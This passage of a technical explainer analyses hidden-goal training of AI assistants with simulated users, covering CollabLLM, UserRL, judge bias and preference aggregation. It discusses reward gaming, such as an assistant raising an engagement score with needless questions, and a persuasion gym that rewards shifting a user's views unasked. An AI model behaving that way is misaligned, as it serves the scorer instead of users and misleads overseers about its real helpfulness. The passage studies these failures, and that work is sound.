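However, the person never saw the rewritten answer, only the original, so a model still has to decide what would have satisfied them. Many answers also have no follow-up. According to Gemini's labels, about one reply in seven drew a critique, and a person who gives up after a bad answer leaves no message. A simulated user can respond to any answer the assistant produces, including ones that appear in no log. It would be reasonable to train on simulated users and use real critiques to check whether the judge marks down the answers that people complained about.

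### Trade-offs that a goal leaves open

Even a complete and accurate goal may not determine which of two answers is better. The designer with the indemnity clause wants to know, in ordinary language, what she might have to pay. One answer covers every exception in 600 words, while another takes 80 words and omits an exception that rarely applies. Both serve her goal, and the choice depends on how much accuracy she would give up for brevity.

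Suppose a judge scores accuracy and brevity from 0 to 1 and combines them with a weight *a*:

$$J(y, z) = a \cdot \text{accuracy}(y) + (1-a) \cdot \text{brevity}(y)$$

If the long answer scores 0.95 for accuracy and 0.40 for brevity, and the short one scores 0.80 and 0.90, the long answer wins only when *a*, the weight on accuracy, is above 0.77. The record of the designer's goal doesn't include *a*, so the judge has to supply it. A language-model judge does this implicitly, and is likely to make a similar trade-off for every user whose record doesn't specify one. The goal then affects what the answers cover, while the judge's preferences determine their length and tone.

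Developers could write these preferences into the goal. Malaviya and colleagues' follow-up questions include some about length, tone, format and level of detail. But a user who asks for an answer that is both short and complete has not said which matters more when the two conflict. People may not know until they see a shorter answer and a more complete one, and the amount of extra length they would accept may vary. The designer might accept a much longer answer to avoid a serious error, but not one extra sentence to avoid a trivial one.

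The same person may also make different trade-offs from one task to the next. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *EpiPersona* that many personalized reward models confuse lasting traits with what mattered on one occasion. Their method converts each past choice into one of a limited set of codes shared by all users, then combines a user's codes with the current request to predict the next choice. They report better predictions than earlier methods, especially when the new situation differs from the old ones. This supports keeping a user's general tastes separate from the goal of a single request, but the method requires real past choices, which a simulated user doesn't have.

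### When one model writes the goal and judges the answer

In the image task, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite prepares the hidden details and their checks, plays the user, and judges the result. Only the assistant is a different model. Using one model for these steps is convenient and keeps them compatible, but a mistake in one step can go unnoticed in the others.

Suppose the model misreads a description and records that the birds are on the sign instead of the light pole. When it plays the user, it may repeat the mistake when answering the assistant's question. As the judge, it then checks for birds on the sign and finds them. The assistant gets full reward for a wrong picture, and none of the pipeline's scores reveal the error.

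Shared assumptions are harder to detect than misreadings. If a goal doesn't mention a budget, the model that wrote it and the model that judges the answer may both assume a middle-class user with a car. An assistant would then lose no points for recommending a drive to a particular shop. A judge may also favor answers written in the style of its own model family, so Malaviya and colleagues kept the models they were comparing off their panel of AI judges.

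Extra votes from the same judge do little to correct such errors. If each of *n* votes has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two votes have correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Using 32 votes reduces the variance to 3 percent of its original value if the errors are independent, but only to 52 percent if they have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of votes can bring it below 50 percent. Banerjee and colleagues' judge compared each pair 32 times, and its verdicts may therefore have been very stable but wrong in the same way each time.

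Using models from several companies helps only as far as their errors differ. In Malaviya and colleagues' study, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all judged every follow-up question important, but most human reviewers rejected about a quarter of the ones they checked. Similar training data may lead different models to the same assumptions.

In the latent-feedback study, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the user intents, rating labels and reference ratings, and also graded the assistant's final test. If Gemini rates a certain kind of answer too highly, the simulator can learn that bias and reward such answers in training, and Gemini's final grades can then count the result as an improvement. The real ratings in SimulatorArena provide an outside check on the simulator, but the study has no human ratings of the trained assistants.

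## CollabLLM: a complete training loop

CollabLLM is among the most complete published examples of hidden-goal training. It combines a recorded goal, a simulated user who reveals it gradually, and a score based on the result. CollabLLM also tested the trained assistant with 201 people.

CollabLLM was meant to fix a weakness of ordinary preference training, which rewards one response at a time. To illustrate the problem, Wu and colleagues quote the journalist Casey Newton, who asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, to help him buy groceries. Operator began searching for milk in Des Moines, Iowa, without asking where he lived or which store he used. A judge that sees only the next message has little reason to prefer a question to an attempt, because a question doesn't yet answer the request. CollabLLM scores a response by how the rest of the conversation turns out.

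### One response through the loop

In one published example, a user wants a Python function that tokenizes a text file, which here means splitting the text into words, with a library called NLTK. The simulated user has the full problem, but its first message gives only part of it. Training on this message works as follows:

1. **Sample candidates.** The assistant writes several responses to the same message. One gives code immediately, and the code also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another asks which tokenizer to use and how to handle errors, and says it will leave the punctuation in unless told otherwise.
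2. **Continue each conversation.** GPT-4o-mini, following the role-play prompt described earlier, answers as the user, and the conversation runs for up to two more turns. The program does this three times for each candidate.
3. **Score the outcomes.** Each simulated conversation gets a score for how well it ended.
4. **Rank the candidates.** A candidate's reward is the average score of its simulated conversations.
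5. **Train.** The best and worst candidates form a preference pair for DPO. Developers can also use the rewards directly in reinforcement learning.

To build a longer training conversation, the program keeps the best candidate and the user's reply to it, then repeats the process for the next turn. Wu and colleagues made 500 conversations this way for each of three tasks, averaging about five turns, with GPT-4o writing the assistant's side. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on this data, either to imitate the winning responses or with DPO on the pairs. They then continued training online, where Llama wrote the candidates itself and learned from their rewards. They used online DPO for the DPO model and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model, for the imitation model.

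All candidates for a turn share the same history, so the difference between their average scores estimates the effect of the response itself. Wu and colleagues present this as an advantage over methods that score only finished conversations, where a good result may be due to something else in the conversation. But they estimate a response's effect on GPT-4o-mini playing a user, and a real person might ignore the response's questions or answer them differently.

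### The multiturn-aware reward

Wu and colleagues write the hidden goal as *g*. If *h* is the conversation so far, *m* a candidate response and *f* the turns that might follow, the multiturn-aware reward is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h,\, m)}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

This is the expected score of the whole conversation, averaged over possible continuations. The score *R\** of a conversation *t* has three parts:

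$$R^*(t \mid g) \approx S\big(\mathrm{Extract}(t),\, y_g\big) - \min\big[\lambda \cdot \mathrm{tokens}(t),\, 1\big] + R_{\mathrm{LLM}}(t)$$

The first part compares the final solution extracted from the conversation with a reference solution, *y_g*. The second is a length penalty, capped at 1 and based on the number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). The third is a score from 0 to 1 that an AI judge gives for engagement. Only the first part depends on *g* in this formula, and Wu and colleagues describe the other two as goal-agnostic.

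With invented scores for the tokenizer example, and the λ of 0.0005 that Wu and colleagues used for coding, the calculation might look like this:

| Candidate | Simulated future | Code passes | Token penalty | Engagement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code | 1 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| | 3 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Asks questions | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
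| | 2 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| | 3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The candidate that asks questions wins, averaging 0.90 against −0.03 for the one that writes code. It would win even without the engagement score, because it leads to working code more often and in fewer tokens. But if both candidates had the same success rate and length, it would still win by 0.5 on engagement alone.

Three simulated futures give only a rough estimate. For code that either passes or fails, the success rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so one lucky continuation can change which candidate wins. The look-ahead is also short, so a question gets no credit for the final result if its benefit appears more than two turns later.

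The cap on the length penalty limits what the model can learn from it. With the λ used for coding and mathematics, the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens and doesn't increase beyond that. The untrained model averaged 3,400 tokens per conversation in the mathematics test, already past that point. For documents, λ is 0.0001, so the penalty reaches its maximum at 10,000 tokens.

### The three tasks

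Wu and colleagues adapted three existing collections of articles and problems:

| Task | Source of the goal | Test of success | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | An article published on the website Medium | Overlap with the article (BLEU) | 100 articles |
| Coding | A programming problem from BigCodeBench | Share of solutions that pass | 600 problems |
| Mathematics | A problem at the hardest level of the MATH collection | AI judge compares the final answer with the known one | 200 problems |

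BLEU measures how many short sequences of words a draft shares with a reference text. It was developed for machine translation, where a good output should use much the same words as the reference. For the reason given earlier, BLEU is too strict for articles, and even an assistant that learned everything the user wanted could score low.

Coding and mathematics have more reliable tests, but their simulated users are less realistic. In one mathematics example, the problem gives the coordinates of a point and asks for those of another point, with one angle doubled. The simulated user first asks how to convert between coordinate systems in general and gives the numbers only later. A student with this problem would probably paste it in. The task tests whether an assistant can recover information the simulator withholds, but it's weak evidence about what students leave out.

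### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues compared the trained models with the original Llama and with a "proactive" version of it, which had instructions to ask clarifying questions and offer suggestions. A separate model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated interactivity, their name for engagement in the results. All figures are out of 100:

| | Document BLEU | Interactivity | Code pass rate | Interactivity | Math accuracy | Interactivity |
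|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 46.0 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 44.0 |
| Proactive prompt | 35.0 | 62.0 | 11.0 | 33.7 | 12.5 | 46.0 |
| Imitation only | 35.2 | 68.0 | 11.7 | 42.0 | 13.5 | 58.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 40.7 | 13.0 | 52.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 82.0 | 12.3 | 46.7 | 15.5 | 50.0 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 92.0 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.5 | 60.0 |

Compared with the proactive prompt, online DPO raised document BLEU from 35.0 to 36.8, the code pass rate from 11.0 to 13.0 percent and math accuracy from 12.5 to 16.5 percent. Conversations also became 8 to 18 percent shorter, depending on the task. In the conference abstract, Wu and colleagues report average increases of 18.5 percent in task performance and 46.3 percent in interactivity.

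Those averages are relative gains, and the absolute gains are small. In mathematics, a 32 percent relative improvement means 33 correct problems out of 200 instead of 25. A difference of eight problems could easily arise by chance, and so could the difference of 12 out of 600 in coding. Still, all four trained models beat the proactive prompt on all three tasks, which makes it less likely that the whole improvement is due to chance.

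The interactivity average also mixes baselines. The published 36.4 percent gain for mathematics compares a score of 60 with the untrained model's 44, while the other gains are measured against the proactive prompt. Using the prompt's mathematics score of 46 instead would lower the average only slightly, from 46.3 to about 44.4 percent. Interactivity still improved far more than task performance.

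### How much of the gain is engagement

On documents, moving from the proactive prompt to online DPO adds 0.018 to the reward through a higher BLEU score, 0.018 through shorter conversations and 0.30 through the engagement score, interactivity. If the terms count equally, as in the reward formula, interactivity accounts for about nine-tenths of the improvement. This gives a sense of how much engagement could influence training, but these are test results, and the proportions during training may have been different.

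An assistant can easily raise this score by asking questions, because the judge's instructions reserve the highest of three ratings for an assistant that, among other things, "asks all relevant questions". The judge sees the problem and the correct answer, so it could in principle recognize which questions matter. But the judge is instructed to rate interactivity separately from accuracy, so a question can raise the score even when the user's reply wouldn't change the result.

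The two online methods also show that task success can be higher when engagement is lower. PPO produced better documents and code than online DPO but scored lower on interactivity for both. If engagement were simply a sign that the assistant had understood the goal better, the two scores should rise together more consistently.

Engagement may still be valuable. A person might enjoy being asked about their essay, or think more clearly because of it, and BLEU wouldn't measure either. But a developer can't tell from these results whether the assistant learned to find out what the user wants or learned to look interested. Training with the look-ahead but without the engagement score could show which, but the published comparison of reward designs doesn't include that version.

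Testing the parts of CollabLLM's reward separately would be easy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a later implementation that CollabLLM's first author helped write for an open-source training library, lets developers change or remove each part. Its example gives accuracy and interactivity a weight of 1 each and subtracts 0.0001 per token.

### Whether looking ahead helps

Wu and colleagues tested whether the look-ahead itself matters, using the document task. They trained with three rewards that consider only the immediate response: an AI judge's rating of helpfulness, the task score alone, and the task score combined with the length and engagement terms. They also trained with the multiturn-aware reward, using a look-ahead of one, two or three turns.

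Looking further ahead generally gave better results, but CollabLLM uses two turns because simulating three takes more compute. But for documents, the choice of reward mainly affected how the assistant behaved, with interactivity ranging from about 54 to 70. It made little difference to how closely the assistant's draft matched the article, as BLEU stayed between 36.5 and 37.3 for all the rewards.

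The case for looking ahead is clearer in the tokenizer example. The helpfulness judge scored the response with code higher because it looked more complete. Both responses had a task score of zero, since the code was wrong and the other response asked questions without giving any code. Only the look-ahead rewards gave the questions a large advantage, because the user's answers led to a correct solution within the next few turns.

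In the full conversations, the simulated user corrected several of the untrained model's assumptions, but the model's final code still failed. CollabLLM's code passed every test. Its question about which version of NLTK the user had seems not to have helped, because the simulated user hadn't noticed the version and the assistant went on without it. A person might not mind one such question, but the engagement score doesn't penalize the assistant for asking it.

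### Questions that need no clarification

Wu and colleagues also tested whether an assistant trained on coding would ask questions at the right time on a different task. They used Abg-CoQA, a collection of short stories with questions, some of them ambiguous. In one story, a child visits the zoo with her grandparents, goes home and is put to bed. The question "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child.

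The test counts a response as correct if the assistant asks for clarification on an ambiguous question or answers a clear one directly. It doesn't measure whether the direct answer is right.

| | Ambiguous | Clear | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% | 55.5% |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 90.4% | 53.3% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% | 62.6% |

CollabLLM recognized far more of the ambiguous questions, without any training on this kind of task. But it also asked for clarification on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from about 10 percent before training. The training had partly taught it to ask more often, whether or not the question needed it.

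The average in the last column gives both kinds of question equal weight. The same figures imply that CollabLLM makes more correct choices overall than the untrained model only if at least a third of the questions are ambiguous. A service whose users mostly send clear requests would therefore get more correct choices from the untrained model. But this count treats an unnecessary question and a wrong assumption as equally bad, and the unnecessary question may inconvenience a user much less.

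### The study with 201 crowd workers

Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person wrote a document with one of three assistants, assigned at random and not identified: the untrained Llama, the same model with the proactive prompt, or CollabLLM. The procedure was:

1. The program assigned a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and the participant chose a topic from a preset list.
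2. The participant wrote short answers to at least six questions about the topic, as private notes that the assistant couldn't see.
3. The participant exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant, aiming for a document of 200 to 500 words. The instructions said to share the notes gradually.
4. The participant rated the interaction from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges, then rated the finished document and the interaction as a whole.

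Participants gave CollabLLM's documents an average of 8.50. The other published figures compare it with the untrained model:

| | Untrained | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Document rated good or better | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Document rated very good | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

The 17.6 percent rise in satisfaction reported in the abstract matches the difference between 39.3 and 56.9, which is in percentage points. Average ratings changed much less. In a Microsoft blog post, Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM beat the better of the two baselines by 0.12 points out of ten on document quality and 0.14 on the interaction.

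The percentages are consistent with groups of 58 people who used CollabLLM and 61 who used the untrained model. At those sizes, the 17.6-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to about 35 points.

People also finished in 10.4 percent less time (129 seconds) with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and in 15.6 percent less time than with the proactive prompt. The second comparison is encouraging because both assistants ask questions, and CollabLLM seems to have asked better ones. Ratings of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while ratings of the other two rose over the conversation.

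The written comments help explain the ratings. One person said the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another said the proactive version kept asking the same questions. People praised CollabLLM for raising things they hadn't thought of and for helping them work on one part of a story at a time. But one complained that it had too little information about a recent sporting event and asked for details they had already given. Some found its writing bland and had to put in extra effort to make it personal.

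This test is better than the simulated one in one important respect, because participants started with rough notes instead of a finished article and judged the results themselves. This is closer to Taylor's account of people who work out what they want by talking about it. The instructions also encouraged participants to write something useful in their own lives.

However, participants chose their topics from a list, which for creative writing included a detective story in a neon-lit city, a mermaid tale and a space western. Someone paid $10 for a conversation about the mermaid tale may have come to care about it, but they hadn't come looking for help with one. As with the crowdworkers who played airline customers, people with a real need might behave differently.

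The study's rules also favored an assistant trained for long conversations. Participants had to continue for at least eight exchanges, even if the second draft was good enough, and were told to reveal their notes gradually, which made them act more like the simulated user. Both rules gave the assistant more chances to ask useful questions than it would have with someone who pastes in all their notes and leaves with the first acceptable draft. Suh and colleagues later found that training on role-played users produced no gain with real people.

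### UserRL and other successors

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained assistants in simulated tasks called gyms. In one, the assistant helps a user book travel. In others, it has to guess what the user is thinking of or find out what a vague request leaves out. A language model plays the user, but fixed rules decide when the assistant has made progress. The reward has no separate score for engagement.

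Instead of simulating futures for each candidate response, UserRL scores whole conversations. The assistant attempts the same task eight times, and training favors the attempts that did better than the group's average. If turn *j* earns *r_j*, and *T* is the number of turns, the score of an attempt is

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j$$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards worth less. With a γ of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.81 on the third turn and 0.48 on the eighth. This encourages speed, much as CollabLLM's token penalty does, but it counts turns instead of words. A long message costs nothing extra.

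The method that worked best for Qian and colleagues gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. It needs less simulation than CollabLLM, but it rewards a pointless question as much as a useful one if both occur in a successful attempt. Rewarding each turn only for its own immediate progress worked worse, because most turns earned nothing and training collapsed. Giving more credit to turns shortly before a reward did no better than equal credit.

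They trained two Qwen3 models on five gyms and tested them on those and three others. In the table, "Sum" means adding up the rewards without a discount, and GPT-4o played the user in the tests:

| | Average of all gyms | Travel booking | Vague requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.293 | 0.141 | 1.740 |
| Qwen3-4B, sum | 0.466 | 0.446 | 1.715 |
| Qwen3-4B, discounted | 0.527 | 0.509 | 1.808 |
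| Qwen3-8B, sum | 0.508 | 0.505 | 1.628 |
| Qwen3-8B, discounted | 0.565 | 0.573 | 1.818 |
| GPT-4o | 0.445 | 0.364 | 1.898 |

The discount clearly helped, and both small models beat GPT-4o on average. But travel booking makes up nearly half of the test problems and accounts for almost three-quarters of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain over its untrained version. The same model improved by only 0.07 on vague requests, which Qian and colleagues had kept out of training, so it learned the practiced tasks well without getting much better at clarifying what a user means.

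The gym for vague requests scores questions more strictly than CollabLLM's engagement judge does. A question earns 1.0 for addressing a very important missing detail, 0.7 for a moderately important one and 0.4 for a minor one, and loses 0.2 for each additional detail it covers. CollabLLM's message about the tokenizer would lose points here because it covered several details at once, although many people would rather answer three questions in one message than receive three messages.

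When the assistant asks a question, the simulated user in this gym invents a plausible preference without access to the list of missing details. A separate model call checks which details on the list the question addressed, so the score depends only on what the assistant asks. It doesn't measure whether the assistant could use the answer to give the user what they wanted.

*CollabBench* (2026) goes further than CollabLLM in rewarding the conversation itself. It combines a score for completing the task with a reward at every step, part of which encourages the assistant to communicate. An AI judge also uses a profile of the simulated partner to rate each step for qualities such as helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy. The profile could make these ratings more suited to the individual than CollabLLM's general engagement score, but the assistant could still be rewarded for communication that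 achieves nothing.

A rule-based reward doesn't necessarily serve the user either. In UserRL's persuasion gym, the simulated user initially agrees strongly with a controversial claim, and the assistant gets a higher reward the further it moves the user toward disagreement, even though the user hasn't asked to be persuaded. The reward also depends heavily on which model plays the user. *MIMESIS* (2026) retested UserRL-trained agents with newer models in that role, and the persuasion score was 45.2 out of 100 with GPT-5.6 but 8.7 with Kimi K3.

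## What an assistant can learn from a goal it never sees

CollabLLM and UserRL reward an assistant for serving a goal that it never receives. The assistant can still learn from the goal because, over many training examples, similar requests come with different goals, and some answers score better across them than others. What it learns depends on which goals the pipeline pairs with a request and how often each one occurs. If real users who send the same request have those goals in different proportions, training can raise the assistant's score while making it worse for them.

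### The average that training rewards

The derivation below is not from a published source, but it needs only the definitions of the pipeline's parts. Suppose the assistant gives a single response. The pipeline draws a goal *z* with probability *P(z)*, the user simulator turns it into a request *x* with probability *P(x | z)*, and the assistant answers from *x* alone. Its expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[J] = \sum_z P(z) \sum_x P(x \mid z) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, J(y, z)$$

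By Bayes' rule, *P(z) P(x | z)* equals *P(x) P(z | x)*, so one can group the terms by request:

$$\mathbb{E}[J] = \sum_x P(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \Big[ \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, J(y, z) \Big]$$

The bracket is the average score of response *y* over the goals that the pipeline pairs with *x*. The assistant can choose its response to each request separately, so it does best with

$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, J(y, z)$$

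In practice, few requests are identical, so the model averages over requests that it treats as alike.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, derive a version with the KL penalty for a single model that serves several types of user. The best policy follows the formula behind DPO, with the average reward across types in place of a single reward. They also give a reason to aim for the average. Comparisons show only how much better one response is than another for each type, so adding a constant to all of one type's rewards fits the data equally well. The result of a rule such as maximizing the reward of the worst-off type would depend on that constant. Under mild assumptions, only a weighted sum avoids this, and giving each person equal weight yields the average.

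The bracket has the same form as the earlier formula for the best possible goal-blind judge, but uses the pipeline's *P(z | x)* instead of the judge's own assumption. Hiding a goal is therefore a way of computing an average over goals, and a good enough judge could compute that average without hidden goals. It would list the plausible goals behind a request, score a response against each, and average the scores by likelihood. Malaviya and colleagues already have a model list possible contexts for a query, though their judges see only one context at a time.

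### What the recorded goal adds

Writing a request from a goal is much easier than inferring the goals behind a request. To infer them, a judge would have to estimate how common each goal is and how likely a person with that goal would be to word the request that way. A pipeline that starts with the goal avoids this calculation. Each pair it produces is an exact sample from the pipeline's own joint distribution of goals and requests, so the goals paired with a given request occur in the proportions *P(z | x)*.

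A specific goal also gives the judge something to check besides tone and tidiness. In the study by Malaviya and colleagues, judges cited style less often once they had context. The hidden goal can therefore improve training even when the model that wrote it has no special knowledge of users.

A recorded goal can't supply facts about people that its generator lacks. If a model invents the goals, writes the requests and judges the responses, everything the assistant learns about users comes from that model. Suppose most people who paste in a lease want to know whether they can keep a dog, but the model rarely generates that goal. Generating a million goals would only give a more precise estimate of the model's mistaken proportions. Goals summarized from conversation logs can add outside information, to the extent that the summaries preserve it.

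### One request, two mixes of users

The layperson and the lawyer who ask about the same contract clause show how much the proportions matter. With invented scores for a plain and a precise answer:

| | Layperson | Lawyer | Average with 40% lawyers | Average with 5% lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| Precise answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

If 40 percent of the pipeline's simulated users are lawyers, the precise answer has the higher average score, 0.66 to 0.40, and an assistant trained on these scores will give it to everyone. If only 5 percent of real users are lawyers, the plain answer would serve them better, by 0.575 to 0.52. The plain answer is better on average whenever fewer than one user in nine is a lawyer. Tests with simulated users drawn from the same mix wouldn't reveal the problem, because the precise answer is better for that mix.

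*P(z | x)* also depends on how the simulator words its requests, so matching the real share of lawyers is not enough. Suppose 5 percent of users are lawyers both in the pipeline and in reality, and real lawyers and laypeople are equally likely to send this exact request. Then 5 percent of the real people who send it are lawyers. But if the simulator uses these words for 38 percent of its lawyers and only 3 percent of its laypeople, perhaps because its laypeople usually explain their situation, then 40 percent of the simulated users who send it are lawyers, and the assistant again learns to give the precise answer. The assistant can therefore learn wrong assumptions about what people want if the simulator's wording is unrealistic, even when its goals are realistic.

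### What a label leaves out

The averages above use the judge's scores, but DPO uses only a label recording which response won. When 40 percent of users are lawyers and the rest are laypeople, a goal-aware judge prefers the precise answer for every lawyer and the plain answer for every layperson. The plain answer therefore wins 60 percent of the labels despite its much lower average score, because a layperson's slight preference (a difference of 0.1) counts as much as a lawyer's strong one (0.8).

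Training on scores and training on labels can therefore push an assistant in opposite directions. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, reinforcement learning on the scores favors the precise answer by exp(0.26/0.1), or about 13 to 1. DPO on the labels favors the plain answer by about 58 to 1, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns its 60 percent win rate into a reward lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

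The plain answer is also better for real users when 5 percent of them are lawyers, so the two errors happen to cancel. A developer who switched from labels to scores without correcting the mix would make the assistant worse for them.

Reinforcement learning can lose the same information if it rescales the rewards. Like UserRL's training, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) favors responses that beat their group's average. The standard version also divides each response's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per group, this leaves only the sign of the difference. The layperson's differences of ±0.05 and the lawyer's of ±0.40 would both become ±1. Pranav M R and colleagues subtract the group average when they train their image assistant but don't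 divide by the standard deviation, so larger differences still have more influence.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

A general theorem describes what labels teach when something affects them that the reward model can't see. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. It can be the labeler's identity, mood or instructions, and a hidden goal also fits the definition. Their theorem assumes that:

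- the set *A* of possible responses is finite
- there is unlimited data, from pairs drawn uniformly at random
- the reward function can assign any value to each response
- given the hidden context, the judge always picks the response with the higher utility, or either one with equal probability if they tie

The last condition still allows for errors, since one can treat a random error as part of the hidden context. Under these conditions, a reward function fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda count:

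$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} p(a \succ b)$$

Here *p(a ≻ b)* is the share of labels that favor *a* over *b* across all hidden contexts, and a response counts as tying with itself. The Borda count is the chance that a response beats one drawn at random. It is named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they outrank. The theorem holds because the best-fitting reward function predicts as many wins for each response as the data contains, apart from a small correction if developers penalize large rewards, so a response that wins more often gets a higher reward.

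With only two responses, the Borda count picks the majority's choice, as in the contract example. Adding a third answer shows how far it can depart from the average. Suppose the assistant could also write a two-part answer, a plain summary followed by the legal detail, and 40 percent of users are lawyers:

| | Layperson | Lawyer | Average | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
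| Two-part answer | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Precise answer | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

The two-part answer is nearly as good as the plain one for laypeople and works well for lawyers, so it has the highest average. The labels rank the plain answer first, even though it is almost useless to two in five users.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot with the same problem. Most of its customers come from high-income families and mildly prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their labels would make the chatbot mention the grant less often, which would slightly help the majority and seriously harm the students who need the money.

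The Borda count also depends on which responses the judge compares. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses, where raising one response's share of the sample from 2 to 4 percent reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. Synthetic pipelines usually sample responses from a model, so changing that model can change which answer ranks highest under the labels, even if the goals and the judge stay the same.

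Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that labels rank responses in the same order as their average scores when hidden context affects each response's score independently, like random noise with the same reasonably shaped distribution for every response. Hidden goals break this condition where they matter most. For example, being a lawyer raises the score of the precise answer and lowers that of the plain one, so the two scores don't vary independently.

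No method can always recover the average value of each response from anonymous labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two responses, one worth 0 to everyone and one that people disagree about. If the disputed response is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, its average is 1. If it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, its average is −1. The labels split evenly in both cases, so no method can tell from them which response is better on average.

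### Recovering the strength of a preference

An inconsistent judge preserves some information about the strength of a preference, because its choices vary more when the difference is small. If the judge in the contract example picked the precise answer for 27 percent of laypeople and all of the lawyers, the plain answer would win only 44 percent of the labels. Training on these labels would favor the precise answer, which has the higher average in the pipeline. Taking the majority of 32 votes for each pair, as Banerjee and colleagues did with their goal-blind judge, would remove this variation and return the plain answer's share to about 60 percent. Recording the share of votes instead would preserve the variation.

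However, this variation doesn't guarantee a good average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study people who choose between responses with probability σ(*b* × difference in utility), where utilities lie between 0 and 1 and a larger *b* means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the best attainable average utility divided by the trained model's average, in the worst case. If each person gives only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about *b*/2. When *b* is 10, this means that for some population the model achieves only about a fifth of the best attainable average. For large *b*, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can be about twice this limit, or much higher when the model must stay close to its starting point.

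Hidden-goal pipelines can avoid this limit because the developer has the goal behind each label and can ask the judge for a score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a reward function to utilities by least squares, rather than to labels, recovers each response's average utility. But the scores have to be accurate, and Singh and colleagues chose comparisons for FSPO because they had found scores noisy.

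Scores also have to be comparable across goals. If the judge scales each user's scores so that the best available answer gets 1 and the worst gets 0, the layperson's slight preference again looks as strong as the lawyer's. A checklist or a test of whether code runs gives a common scale, but it may not be a fair one. Meeting half of the lawyer's requirements may leave the lawyer worse off than meeting half of the layperson's leaves the layperson. There is no neutral way to weigh one person's improvement against another's, so any scores the judge assigns reflect an implicit choice about how to do it.

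### When the assistant can ask

So far the assistant has had to choose an answer without learning who is asking. Suppose it can first ask who the explanation is for, and the reply always reveals the user's goal. The value of information measures how much the best answer improves, on average, once the assistant has the reply. Pranav M R and colleagues use it as the basis of their training. For a question *q* with possible replies *o*, it is

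$$V(q \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}\big[J(y,z) \mid x, q, o\big]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}\big[J(y,z) \mid x\big]$$

The first term is the average score when the assistant chooses its answer after the reply, and the second is the best average it can get without asking. Suppose the only options are the plain and precise answers. After the reply, laypeople get the plain answer, which scores 0.6, and lawyers get the precise answer, which scores 0.9. With 40 percent lawyers, the average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72. The best answer without asking averages 0.66, so the question is worth 0.06. With 5 percent lawyers, it is worth 0.615 − 0.575 = 0.04.

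A question also costs the user time. If that cost is 0.05 on the same scale, asking pays in the simulation but not with real users. The value changes with the share of lawyers as follows:

| Share of lawyers | Best average without asking | Average after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.590 (plain) | 0.606 | 0.016 |
| 5% | 0.575 (plain) | 0.615 | 0.040 |
| 11% | 0.544 (either) | 0.633 | 0.089 |
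| 40% | 0.660 (precise) | 0.720 | 0.060 |
| 80% | 0.820 (precise) | 0.840 | 0.020 |

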